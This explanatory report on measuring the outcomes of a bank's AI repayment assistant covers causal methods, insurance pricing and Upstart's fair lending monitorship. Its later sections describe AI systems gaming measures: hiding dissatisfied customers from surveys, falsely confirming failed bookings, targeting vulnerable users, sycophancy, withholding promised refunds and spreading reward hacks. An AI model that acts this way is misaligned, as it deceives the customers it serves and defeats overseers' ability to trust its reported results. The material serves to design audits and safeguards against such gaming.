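In December 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reported on FCA research by Barakov and colleagues that did adjust for expected claims costs. After the adjustment, the gap in Luton was only £28. The researchers' model explained about 83% of the variation in premiums (on a logarithmic scale), so it is much stronger evidence about why prices differ between areas.

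The analysis leaves some doubt about whether insurers estimate claims costs fairly. When the researchers excluded policies with no recorded claims payment, actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority ethnic share of an area increased. That would support the higher premiums, but some of the excluded policies may have had unpaid or unreported claims.

Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) describes a similar test by University of Bristol researchers, who collected over 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Drivers in more deprived areas faced an uplift of 15% to 20% that the researchers could not link directly to the risk factors they examined. Insurers may have been pricing for other risks, so this does not prove that they overcharged.

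### Why changing one attribute is not enough

A name test shows whether a system treats the same application differently under another name. Because it holds the rest of the application fixed, it does not show what a person would have paid if they had belonged to a different ethnic group all their life. They might then live in another area, do another job and drive another car, partly because of how landlords and employers treated them.

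Citizens Advice's figures show how much this can matter. It estimated that 26% of people of colour in England, but only 2% of white people, lived in the areas with higher prices. If everyone there paid £280 more and prices were otherwise equal, the average gap between the two groups would be:

£280 × (26% − 2%) = £67 a year

A test that changed only names would put the gap at zero.

The same problem arises when a bank changes one input to its own model. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that a customer's plan will fail, and the prediction falls to 20% when the bank changes "no savings account" to "savings account". The drop shows how the model uses that input, but it doesn't show that opening an account would help the customer, because people with savings accounts may also have steadier incomes. Some changes also produce a customer who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with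 20 years of claim-free driving. The model's prediction for such a customer may be meaningless because its training data contains no similar customers.

Matched pairs of simulated customers have the same limit. A real customer with depression may write shorter messages, forget a debt or accept the first offer. The repayment assistant could pass the paired test and still set that customer's payments too high.

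### Before and after, with a comparison group

Suppose 25% of the bank's loan repayment plans failed in the year before it introduced the assistant, and 20% failed in the year after. Some of the improvement might be due to a stronger economy. If the bank's credit card customers carried on agreeing plans with staff, it can use them to estimate how much:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
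| Loan customers (staff, then assistant) | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| Card customers (staff throughout) | 28% | 26% | −2 points |
| Difference in differences | | | −3 points |

This method is called difference in differences. The bank would estimate that the assistant prevented 1,200 failures among its 40,000 customers, instead of the 2,000 it would get from the simple before-and-after comparison.

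The two groups can start with different failure rates. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, the loan customers' rate would also have fallen by 2 points. The bank can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. If a cut in card interest rates caused the whole 2-point fall among card customers, the assistant's true effect would be −5 points.

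The comparison group must also be unaffected by the change. If the assistant freed staff to spend longer with card customers, those customers' plans might fail less often as a result. The bank would then underestimate the assistant's benefit, because the comparison group would have received part of it.

With 10,000 card plans a year, the 95% confidence interval would be about −4.4 to −1.6 points. That interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the trends were not parallel.

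### The FCA's insurance pricing rules

The FCA used a version of this method to evaluate one of its interventions. Some home and motor insurers had been raising prices each year for customers who renewed, a practice called price walking. From 1 January 2022, the FCA required insurers to charge renewing customers no more than they would charge equivalent new customers. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on prices using data from 13 motor insurers and 16 home insurers.

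A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Average motor prices rose by £111 for new customers and £23 for existing ones, but repair costs were also rising sharply. The rules applied to all insurers, so there was no unaffected group to compare against.

The researchers instead compared policies according to how strongly the rules affected them. They grouped policies by underwriter, seller, sales channel and type of cover, then estimated how much the insurer's margin in each group had grown with each extra year a customer stayed. Groups with steeper margin increases had to change more in 2022. If prices then rose by £90 in groups with steep margin increases and £100 in groups with none (invented figures), the estimated saving from the rules would be £10.

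| Market | Estimated effect per policy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | −£6.63 | −£12.59 to −£0.68 |
| Home | No significant effect | Not given |

A saving of £6.63 per policy across 27.9 million motor policies comes to about £185 million a year. Chan and colleagues estimate the saving over ten years at £1.6 billion, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA's original forecast for motor insurance, £2.5 billion, is within that range.

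They found strong evidence of parallel trends before 2022. It is less certain that the trends would have stayed parallel through the inflation that followed, and the Consumer Duty also came into force during the study period. The least affected groups may not be a clean comparison either. The FCA expected its rules to make insurers compete harder, and if this lowered prices in every group, the method would miss the shared saving. Insurers that had never used price walking may instead have raised their prices once rivals stopped offering cheap introductory deals, which would make the estimated saving too large.

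The average also combines longstanding customers, who benefited, with new customers, who lost access to some cheap deals. The researchers could not tell which group included more vulnerable people.

Lower prices might also have come with worse cover. Compulsory excesses, the amounts customers must pay towards a claim, rose in motor insurance, but claims payouts were stable. Chan and colleagues found no fall in the number of features included in policies. According to figures they cite from the comparison site Go.Compare, the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the rules began. A quarter of the firms in their sample did not sell such policies, so the sample may have missed much of that growth. Fairer Finance responded that it was "strange" for the FCA to distance itself from the idea that its rules had accelerated the hollowing out of cover.

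### Either side of a threshold

Firms often use a cut-off to decide how to treat customers. Suppose the bank sends people who owe £10,000 or more to staff and everyone else to the assistant. Someone who owes £10,050 is probably much like someone who owes £9,950, so the bank can compare failure rates just above and just below the cut-off. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that failure rates would change smoothly across the cut-off if both sides received the same service.

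Suppose 23% of plans fail among customers who owe £9,000 to £10,000, and 26% among those who owe £10,000 to £11,000. Part of this gap of 3 percentage points may be because people with larger debts find plans harder to keep. If the failure rate rises by 1 point for every extra £1,000 owed, the difference in debt explains 1 point of the gap. The bank can remove the effect of debt size by fitting a line to the results on each side of £10,000 and comparing the two lines at that amount. It would then estimate that plans fail 2 points less often with the assistant.

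Three things could make this estimate wrong:

- **Customers may choose their side.** Someone who owes £10,050 and prefers chat could pay £60 to get below the line. If organised customers do this more often, the assistant will look better than it is. An unusual number of people just below £10,000 would be a warning sign.
- **Something else may change at the same point.** If the bank also freezes interest at £10,000, it can't separate the effect of the freeze from that of the staff.
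- **Some customers may not follow the rule.** If crossing the line raises the share served by staff by only 80 percentage points, the 2-point gap implies an effect of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points for the customers whose service it changed. This calculation assumes that crossing the line affects customers only by changing who serves them.

The result also applies only near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about someone who owes £2,000. Narrowing the band makes the customers more alike but leaves fewer of them. With 800 people on each side, a simple comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, and fitting the lines makes the estimate even less precise.

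### Reweighting past decisions

A bank can sometimes use its records to estimate the results of a policy it has never tried. Suppose the assistant chooses between plan A and plan B, which has lower payments over a longer period. The bank has records for 1,000 customers who owe money to several lenders, 200 of whom are vulnerable. The assistant gave plan B to vulnerable customers with probability 0.5 and to the others with probability 0.1.

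Of the 180 people who received plan B, 114 (63%) kept it. But vulnerable customers made up 56% of this group, compared with 20% of all 1,000 customers, so 63% is a poor estimate of the share who would keep plan B if everyone received it.

To correct for this, the bank divides each success by the probability that the customer would receive plan B. A vulnerable customer who got it stands in for two vulnerable customers, and one of the others stands in for ten people like them:

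| | Customers | Chance of plan B | Received it | Kept it | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Others | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 180 | 114 | | 740 |

The reweighted estimate for giving everyone plan B is 740 / 1,000, or 74%. In general, the estimate is:

(1/n) × Σ (outcome / probability of the decision the customer received)

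Here n is the number of customers in the records. The sum covers only the customers whose actual plan matches the one the new policy would give them, and the outcome is 1 if they kept the plan and 0 if they didn't.

The bank can use the same records to assess other policies. Suppose 40 of the 100 vulnerable customers who received plan A kept it, as did 612 of the 720 other recipients. Plan A's raw success rate is 80%, compared with 63% for plan B. After reweighting, plan A's rate is 76%, only 2 points above plan B's. If the bank gave plan B to vulnerable customers and plan A to everyone else, it could expect 78% to succeed, although it has never used that policy.

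**Small probabilities make the estimate uncertain.** The 74% estimate depends mostly on 80 people, who are each counted ten times. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 81%, so the bank could not be confident that either plan was better. If all 1,000 customers had received plan B, the interval would have been less than half as wide.

**The records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.** Suppose half of the 800 other customers have steady jobs, which the assistant learned in the chat but the bank did not record. The assistant gave plan B to 60 people with steady jobs, of whom 52 kept it, and to 20 people without them, of whom 12 kept it. In total, 64 of the 80 still kept the plan. But weighting the two groups correctly would lower the bank's estimate for giving everyone plan B from 74% to 69%.

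**Every kind of customer must have had some chance of receiving the decision.** If the assistant never gave plan B to people who were out of work, the bank has no similar customers whose results it can use, and would have to guess how unemployed customers would fare on that plan.

These conditions are hard to meet with a language model. The assistant may choose a plan without recording a probability, so the bank has to estimate one from past choices. A chat also contains many decisions. If the assistant makes ten choices between two equally likely options, about 1 chat in 1,024 will match any particular sequence, or about 39 of the 40,000. A new version may also write things that the old one never would, and the bank can't learn how customers would respond to them by reweighting the old chats.

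### Applicants the lender refused

Lenders face an extreme form of the missing-customer problem. They see whether their borrowers repay, but never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes (the "labels") a model can learn from.

Suppose a lender approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants. A new model would have approved 5,000 of those 6,000, of whom 200 defaulted, and 1,500 of the 4,000 the lender refused. The lender's own records don't show how many of those 1,500 would have defaulted, so the new model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.1%, if none would have, to 26.2%, if all would have.

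Refused applicants may not behave like approved ones with similar records, because the lender's staff might have refused them for reasons they did not record, such as an implausible explanation of a missed payment. Credit files can show how some refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, though those loans may have had different terms and the people who found another lender may not be typical. A threshold comparison can show how receiving a loan affected the later finances of people near the cut-off, but not whether those just below it would have repaid.

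### Upstart's comparison and its monitor

Upstart, a US lending platform, uses machine learning and information such as education to assess loan applicants. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first "no-action letter" to Upstart, stating that it had no present intention to act against the company's model under equal credit law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB gives boost to use of alternative data and machine learning* (2019) notes that Upstart in return had to assess the real-world impact of its methods.

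The CFPB published the results in August 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

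These figures came from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not replicate. Upstart also specified the traditional model used for comparison, and real competitors might have approved more people or charged less. The published results did not show whether borrowers ended up better off. Upstart could have followed the extra borrowers it approved, but it could not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, including any whom the traditional model would have accepted.

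Two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about Upstart's use of education data. In December 2020 they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. It did not find that individual variables were close proxies for race.

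This is consistent with the 2019 results. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, a ratio of 85%. If a new model approves 27% more applicants from each group, the rates rise to about 51% and 43%. The ratio is still 85%, but the gap grows from 6 to about 8 percentage points.

The monitor then looked for models that would reduce the disparity. One would have increased the number of accepted loans by 3.7% and reduced lenders' expected profit by 3.6%. Another would have reduced the disparity further, with 10.5% more loans and 12.2% less profit. The profit estimates assumed that Upstart's existing model predicted repayment correctly, although the monitor found that it overpredicted defaults. If refused applicants were less likely to default than the model predicted, approving more of them would reduce profit by less than estimated.

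The monitor also compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a less discriminatory alternative. On loans from the same period as the training data, the alternative scored 8.9 points worse on Upstart's error measure. On loans made in early 2019, it scored only 0.4 points worse. This suggests a small advantage in development may not last, but the test could use only loans Upstart had made.

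The CFPB ended Upstart's special regulatory treatment in June 2022 by terminating a later no-action letter. Upstart had requested this so that it could change its models. By the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two still disagreed about how accurate a less discriminatory model had to be. The monitor would accept a model whose accuracy fell within the likely range of the existing model's accuracy. Upstart compared the two models' accuracy directly and argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse. The monitor replied that lenders might rarely or never adopt an alternative if it had to match the existing model's accuracy exactly.

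## Gaming of the measures through optimisation

All the methods so far, including randomised trials, need a measure that still reflects customer outcomes while the bank is using it. But the bank will also use its measures to improve the assistant. It might choose the prompt with the best satisfaction scores, or have its supplier train the model on chats that ended in a plan. The figures can then improve while customers do no better, or even worse.

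Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. In one, a firm acts on a proxy that does not cause the outcome. The bank's three-month payment figures could mislead it in this way without any gaming. The other three are choosing a version that scored well by luck, pushing a proxy past the range where it tracks the outcome, and influencing the measurement itself.

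### The luckiest of 20 prompts

Suppose the bank writes 20 versions of the assistant's prompt (its standing instructions) and tries each on 500 customers. The prompts are equally good, and 20% of customers would miss a payment in the first three months with any of them. The results will still differ by chance. Each result's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

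On average, the best of 20 equally good prompts looks about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, which is 3.3 percentage points here. The bank would launch a prompt that seemed to cut missed payments from 20% to 16.7%. Across 40,000 customers, it would expect about 1,300 fewer people to miss a payment, but there would be no real improvement.

The more versions the bank tries, the more the winner's result flatters it:

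| Equally good versions tried | How much better the best one looks, in standard errors | With 500 customers each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.8 points |

If the prompts really differ, choosing the winner still helps on average, but by less than it seems. Suppose the true rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner of 20 will look about 3.8 points better than the average prompt but will really be about 0.9 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to correct, because a statistician can use Bayes' rule to shrink the estimate.

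The bank can also test the winning version again on new customers, because any luck that raised its first score will not carry over to the second. Confirming a gain as small as 0.9 points would take about 31,000 customers on each of two versions, which is more than the bank gets in a year. The bank should therefore record how many versions it tried and ask its supplier to do the same. A supplier that tried 100 prompts and reported only the best result would make an ordinary assistant look excellent.

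### Plans that last because they repay almost nothing

A proxy can track the outcome well over the range a firm has seen and fail beyond it. Suppose each customer owes £3,000, the bank charges interest of 1% a month, and it tunes the assistant to maximise the share of plans that customers keep for 12 months. Lower payments are easier to keep up, so the assistant sets lower payments. The second column below is invented, and the rest follows from the interest rate:

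| Monthly payment | Plans kept for 12 months | Time to clear the debt | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | 70% | 1 year 11 months | £364 |
| £100 | 80% | 3 years | £585 |
| £60 | 88% | 5 years 10 months | £1,180 |
| £40 | 92% | 11 years 8 months | £2,573 |
| £30 | 94% | Never | No limit |

Lowering the payment from £150 to £100 probably helps customers, because many could not afford £150. The failure rate is lowest at £30, but each payment then covers only the interest, and the customer will owe £3,000 indefinitely. A payment that low might suit someone between jobs for a few months, but an assistant tuned only to prevent failures would offer it to everyone.

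*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when optimising a measure becomes harmful. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimising the measure further stops helping the true goal, while under the strong form it damages that goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest-scoring options will tend to be those whose scores are badly wrong, such as the £30 plan.

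This makes small experiments a poor guide to heavy optimisation. A trial that lowered payments from £100 to £90 might show fewer failures and no harm, but the bank would learn little from it about the effect of lowering them to £30. *Embedded Agency* says this kind of failure can happen with little or no warning, because the system starts to behave very differently once it leaves the familiar range.

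### Keeping unhappy customers out of the survey

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied, or 80%. If the bank surveys all of them and everyone answers honestly, it will report 80%. Now suppose the assistant keeps half of the 2,000 dissatisfied customers from receiving the survey:

reported satisfaction = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,000) = 89%

The figure rises by 9 points although nobody is more satisfied. It can also rise while the service gets worse. If true satisfaction fell to 70% and the assistant still kept half of the dissatisfied customers out of the survey, the bank would report 7,000 / 8,500, or 82%. The complaint figures have the same weakness, because the assistant affects what share of complaints the bank records.

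Training can lead an assistant to game a measure even if nobody intends it and the model has no plan to deceive the bank. For example, the survey might appear only when a chat closes normally, so a customer who gives up in anger never sees it. If the bank trains the assistant on survey scores, training will reinforce whatever tended to come before good scores, including leaving difficult chats open until they time out.

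The bank could catch this by counting the surveys sent as well as the answers. In the example, the number sent falls from 10,000 to 9,000. A separate system should choose whom to survey, using a list of everyone who opened a chat.

### Gaming along the customer journey

An assistant tuned to improve its own figures could affect them at almost every stage:

| What the assistant does | Figure that improves | Where the harm might show |
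|---|---|---|
| Soothes customers instead of recording their complaints | Number of complaints | Staff reading a random sample of chats |
| Closes chats early | Time to resolve a query | Customers phoning about the same problem |
| Sends hard cases to staff | The assistant's failure rate | Results for everyone who opened a chat, whoever served them |
| Leaves vulnerability unrecorded | Gap between vulnerable and other customers | An independent survey of customers' needs |
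| Agrees plans that cannot last | Share of chats that end in a plan | Missed payments and new borrowing |

If the bank's assistant passed 2,000 customers to staff, and half of those customers' plans would fail, the assistant's failure rate would drop from 20% to 18.4%. The bank's overall rate would stay the same unless staff served those customers better.

Leaving vulnerability unrecorded could hide a serious problem. At present 24.5% of vulnerable customers' plans fail, compared with 19.5% of other customers' plans. The vulnerable group includes 1,000 customers with health conditions, 380 of whose plans fail. If the assistant stopped recording these customers as vulnerable, the bank would count 600 failures among 3,000 vulnerable customers and 7,400 among the other 37,000, a failure rate of 20% in both groups.

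Most of these behaviours are sometimes right. Transferring a customer who mentions a serious illness is good service, and some chats are short because the question was easy. The bank therefore can't simply forbid them, and a change in how often they happen doesn't prove gaming.

### People under targets

People gamed targets long before AI. Staff at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had demanding targets for selling extra products to existing customers, and many met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. US authorities fined the bank $185 million in 2016, and it later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. The number of accounts per customer had been a reasonable sign of a good relationship until the bank based pay and dismissals on it.

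English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, where the time did not count towards the four hours, until the hospital was confident of meeting the target. Reported waits became much shorter under the targets, and some of that improvement was probably real, so the case is not an argument against having targets.

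Unlike these employees, an AI assistant has no bonus to protect, but training can adjust its behaviour to a score far more precisely than a manager could adjust theirs. The assistant also handles all 40,000 conversations, so one fault in its behaviour can affect every customer within a day.

### Models trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers train a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that almost always behaved well before this training, and other language models played the users.

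In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded. A repayment assistant could fail in the same way, by confirming a plan that the bank's systems had rejected.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in therapy-style chats willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as substance abuse, in those users while treating the other 98% properly. It identified them from background information, which in the main test included hints that they were gullible or dependent. The model also targeted such users without those hints.

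If an assistant treated 2% of the bank's customers, or 800 people, so badly that their failure rate rose from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise only to 20.8%. The bank would miss the cause in its group comparisons unless most of those 800 were in a group it monitored.

Standard published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data.

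Williams and colleagues also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped giving users false information about bookings and began discouraging them from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip. The judge was less able to detect this as harmful.

These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge from ordinary training, but not how common it is. No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn good ratings. They acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but those are also small and old by current standards.

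### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A related failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

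The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the new version with the existing one in an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

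The bank could make the same mistake with a well-run randomised trial. If the trial measured only whether customers liked the chat, it would reliably show that they preferred the new assistant, but a version that approved whatever payment a customer suggested would still score better.

This is the only evidence of AI gaming in this section that comes from a service with real customers, so it deserves more weight than the experiments in judging whether the problem can reach a finished product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also gave no figures for how many users came to harm.

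### Models trained to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Simulated buyers compared pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the buyers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. The win rate below is the share of contests that the trained model won against its original version, where 50% would be a tie:

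| Model and training | Win rate | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% before, 2.41% after |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% before, 2.60% after |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% before, 1.43% after |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% before, 1.27% after |

The paper's headline is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. The test covered 1,024 products, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

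The study's overall pattern is more persuasive. El and Zou also trained models to win simulated votes and social media engagement, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's pitches are still hard to reconcile with the idea of a bargain, since they became more misleading for almost no gain in sales.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, but they only stated a preference and did not buy anything.

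### Refunds in a simulated business

In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The balance is an accurate measure of profit, but it reflects unfair treatment of customers only when that treatment costs the business money.

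Andon Labs' founders described on a podcast, Latent Space's *Reality*, how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to a simulated customer's request for a refund on a faulty product but never paid it. In its written reasoning, the model had weighed honesty against the need to save every dollar. A monitoring system that checked only the emails would have recorded the complaint as resolved in the customer's favour.

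The behaviour has varied between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception in a later model, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiating tactics had returned in the model it covered. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so an agent did not have to withhold refunds to succeed.

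The founders said on Latent Space that the misconduct stopped when they told a model that only its ethics counted, and got worse when they told it that it was in a simulation. A bank that gave its assistant clear rules about customers could expect better behaviour than these tests show. The closest real trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. However, that model is much older than the models that withheld refunds.

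### Cheating that spreads between agents

Firms increasingly run many AI agents that share records of each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 laboratory experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating can spread through such records. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could report the fault or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test.

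Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. This change came from what the agents had read, without any retraining. Results differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents sometimes carried cheating over to a new problem. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

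The bank could create similar conditions by giving its assistant past chats marked "resolved" as examples to follow. If some of those customers had given up, the assistant might learn to close chats early. It is uncertain whether this would happen, because every task in the study was a programming problem that could not be passed without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

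### Measures that nobody trains on

A firm can hold back some measures from training and use them only to check the results. For example, a bank might tune its assistant on customer satisfaction and keep affordability reviews out of the tuning. If satisfaction rose while affordability results worsened, the bank would have good reason to suspect gaming.

A held-back measure loses its value if the bank keeps using it to select versions, because a harmful version may eventually pass by luck, just as confusing wording can pass a comprehension test if a firm repeats the test often enough. The bank should limit the number of attempts and use new test cases each time. The held-back measure also has to cover the relevant harm. The toxicity and sycophancy tests in the study by Williams and colleagues were not used in training, but they did not measure the harmful behaviour that the model had learned.

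### Random audits

In a random audit, staff review chats chosen in a way the assistant cannot predict. The sample must come from everyone who opened a chat, including those who left without a plan. If the assistant mistreated 800 of the 40,000 customers, a random sample of 2,000 chats would include about 40 of their chats. Even if reviewers recognised only a quarter of these, they would have about ten cases to investigate.

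Audits are worse at catching subtle behaviour, such as steering a customer away from asking for help. Finding a fault also does not stop it, because a model will keep behaving the same way until the bank changes it or its instructions, whereas an employee who fears an audit may behave better. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

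The bank should therefore remove a bad chat from any examples the assistant can read, because a "rejected" label may not be enough. Explicit warnings helped more in the same study. One cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

### Outcomes that arrive later

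An assistant can influence a satisfaction score within minutes, but it has much less control over whether a customer is still paying a year later. Delayed outcomes are therefore harder to game, and the bank should give them more weight than anything it measures on the day of the chat.

Outcomes measured later can still be gamed. The £30 plan improves the 12-month failure rate, but its cost appears only in later years. These outcomes are also inconvenient to train on because they take so long to arrive, so the bank's developers will be tempted to go back to early measures, which are easier to game.

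### Measures that pull against each other

The bank can pair measures so that gaming one makes the other worse. It could report resolution time with repeat contact, survey scores with the share of customers surveyed, and the failure rate of repayment plans with the time they take to clear the debt. The last pair would show that the £30 plan rarely fails but takes a very long time to clear the debt.

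Sending hard cases to staff would improve both measures in several of these pairs, because the remaining customers would have quicker chats, fewer repeat contacts and fewer failures. The pairs therefore work only if the bank counts everyone who started with the assistant, including those passed to staff.

Combining a pair of measures into one score for training creates another problem. Suppose the score is the percentage of plans kept, less a penalty for each year needed to clear the debt. The £40 plan in the earlier table scores highest if the penalty is half a point a year, the £60 plan if it is 1 point, and the £100 plan if it is 5 points. The penalty therefore determines how customers pay, but the bank cannot work out the right penalty from the data. Combining signals can also weaken a safeguard, as OpenAI thinks happened when its update added new signals to the one that had restrained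 flattery. A fixed limit is harder to weaken this way, so the bank could require a person to approve any plan that would take more than five years to clear the debt.

### Separating the people who optimise from those who measure

The team that tunes the assistant will naturally prefer measures that show progress, so a different team should define the measures, draw the samples and record the number of attempts. With the 20 prompts, that second team could have insisted that the winning prompt be retested.

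Independent reviewers are of little use unless they can stop a launch. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed a problem, but the company gave more weight to users' reactions. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In the vending test, agents could report problems to management, but according to TechRepublic, every report received an automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

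The separate team may also depend on records that the assistant creates, such as notes on whether a customer is vulnerable. The team therefore has to collect some evidence directly, by reading chats and phoning customers.

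## Who judges the evidence and what they accept

An independent team inside the bank can produce honest figures, but others decide whether they are good enough. The board reads them first, then FCA supervisors may ask for them. If something has gone wrong, an outside reviewer, an ombudsman or a judge may also look at them.

| Who decides | What they decide | Standard | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
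| Board | Whether the firm is complying with the Duty | Whether the directors are satisfied | Outcomes by group, with known gaps |
| FCA supervisors | Whether the firm must change something | A judgement about risk | Outcomes, causes and what the firm did about them |
| Section 166 reviewer | The matters the FCA has specified | Expert opinion | Raw data and customer files |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Whether the firm treated one customer fairly | What is fair and reasonable in the circumstances | That customer's records |
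| Court | Whether the firm broke a legal duty | Usually the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | Proof of the breach and the loss it caused |

### Inside the firm and at the regulator

The board's yearly confirmation covers the whole firm, so directors can reasonably rely on averages if they also see results for the customer groups behind those averages. An executive who is personally accountable for the repayment assistant also needs evidence of their own conduct, because to penalise them for the firm's breach, the FCA would have to show that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Minutes, approvals and records of challenge are the natural evidence of those steps, though they are weak evidence about customers. WilmerHale sees a risk of enforcement where firms do not govern AI decisions as business decisions.

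Supervisors don't need proof to act. The FCA can restrict a firm's business without first establishing a breach if it considers this desirable to protect consumers. A 38% failure rate among customers with health conditions would justify questions as soon as the bank found it, even though nobody yet knew the cause.

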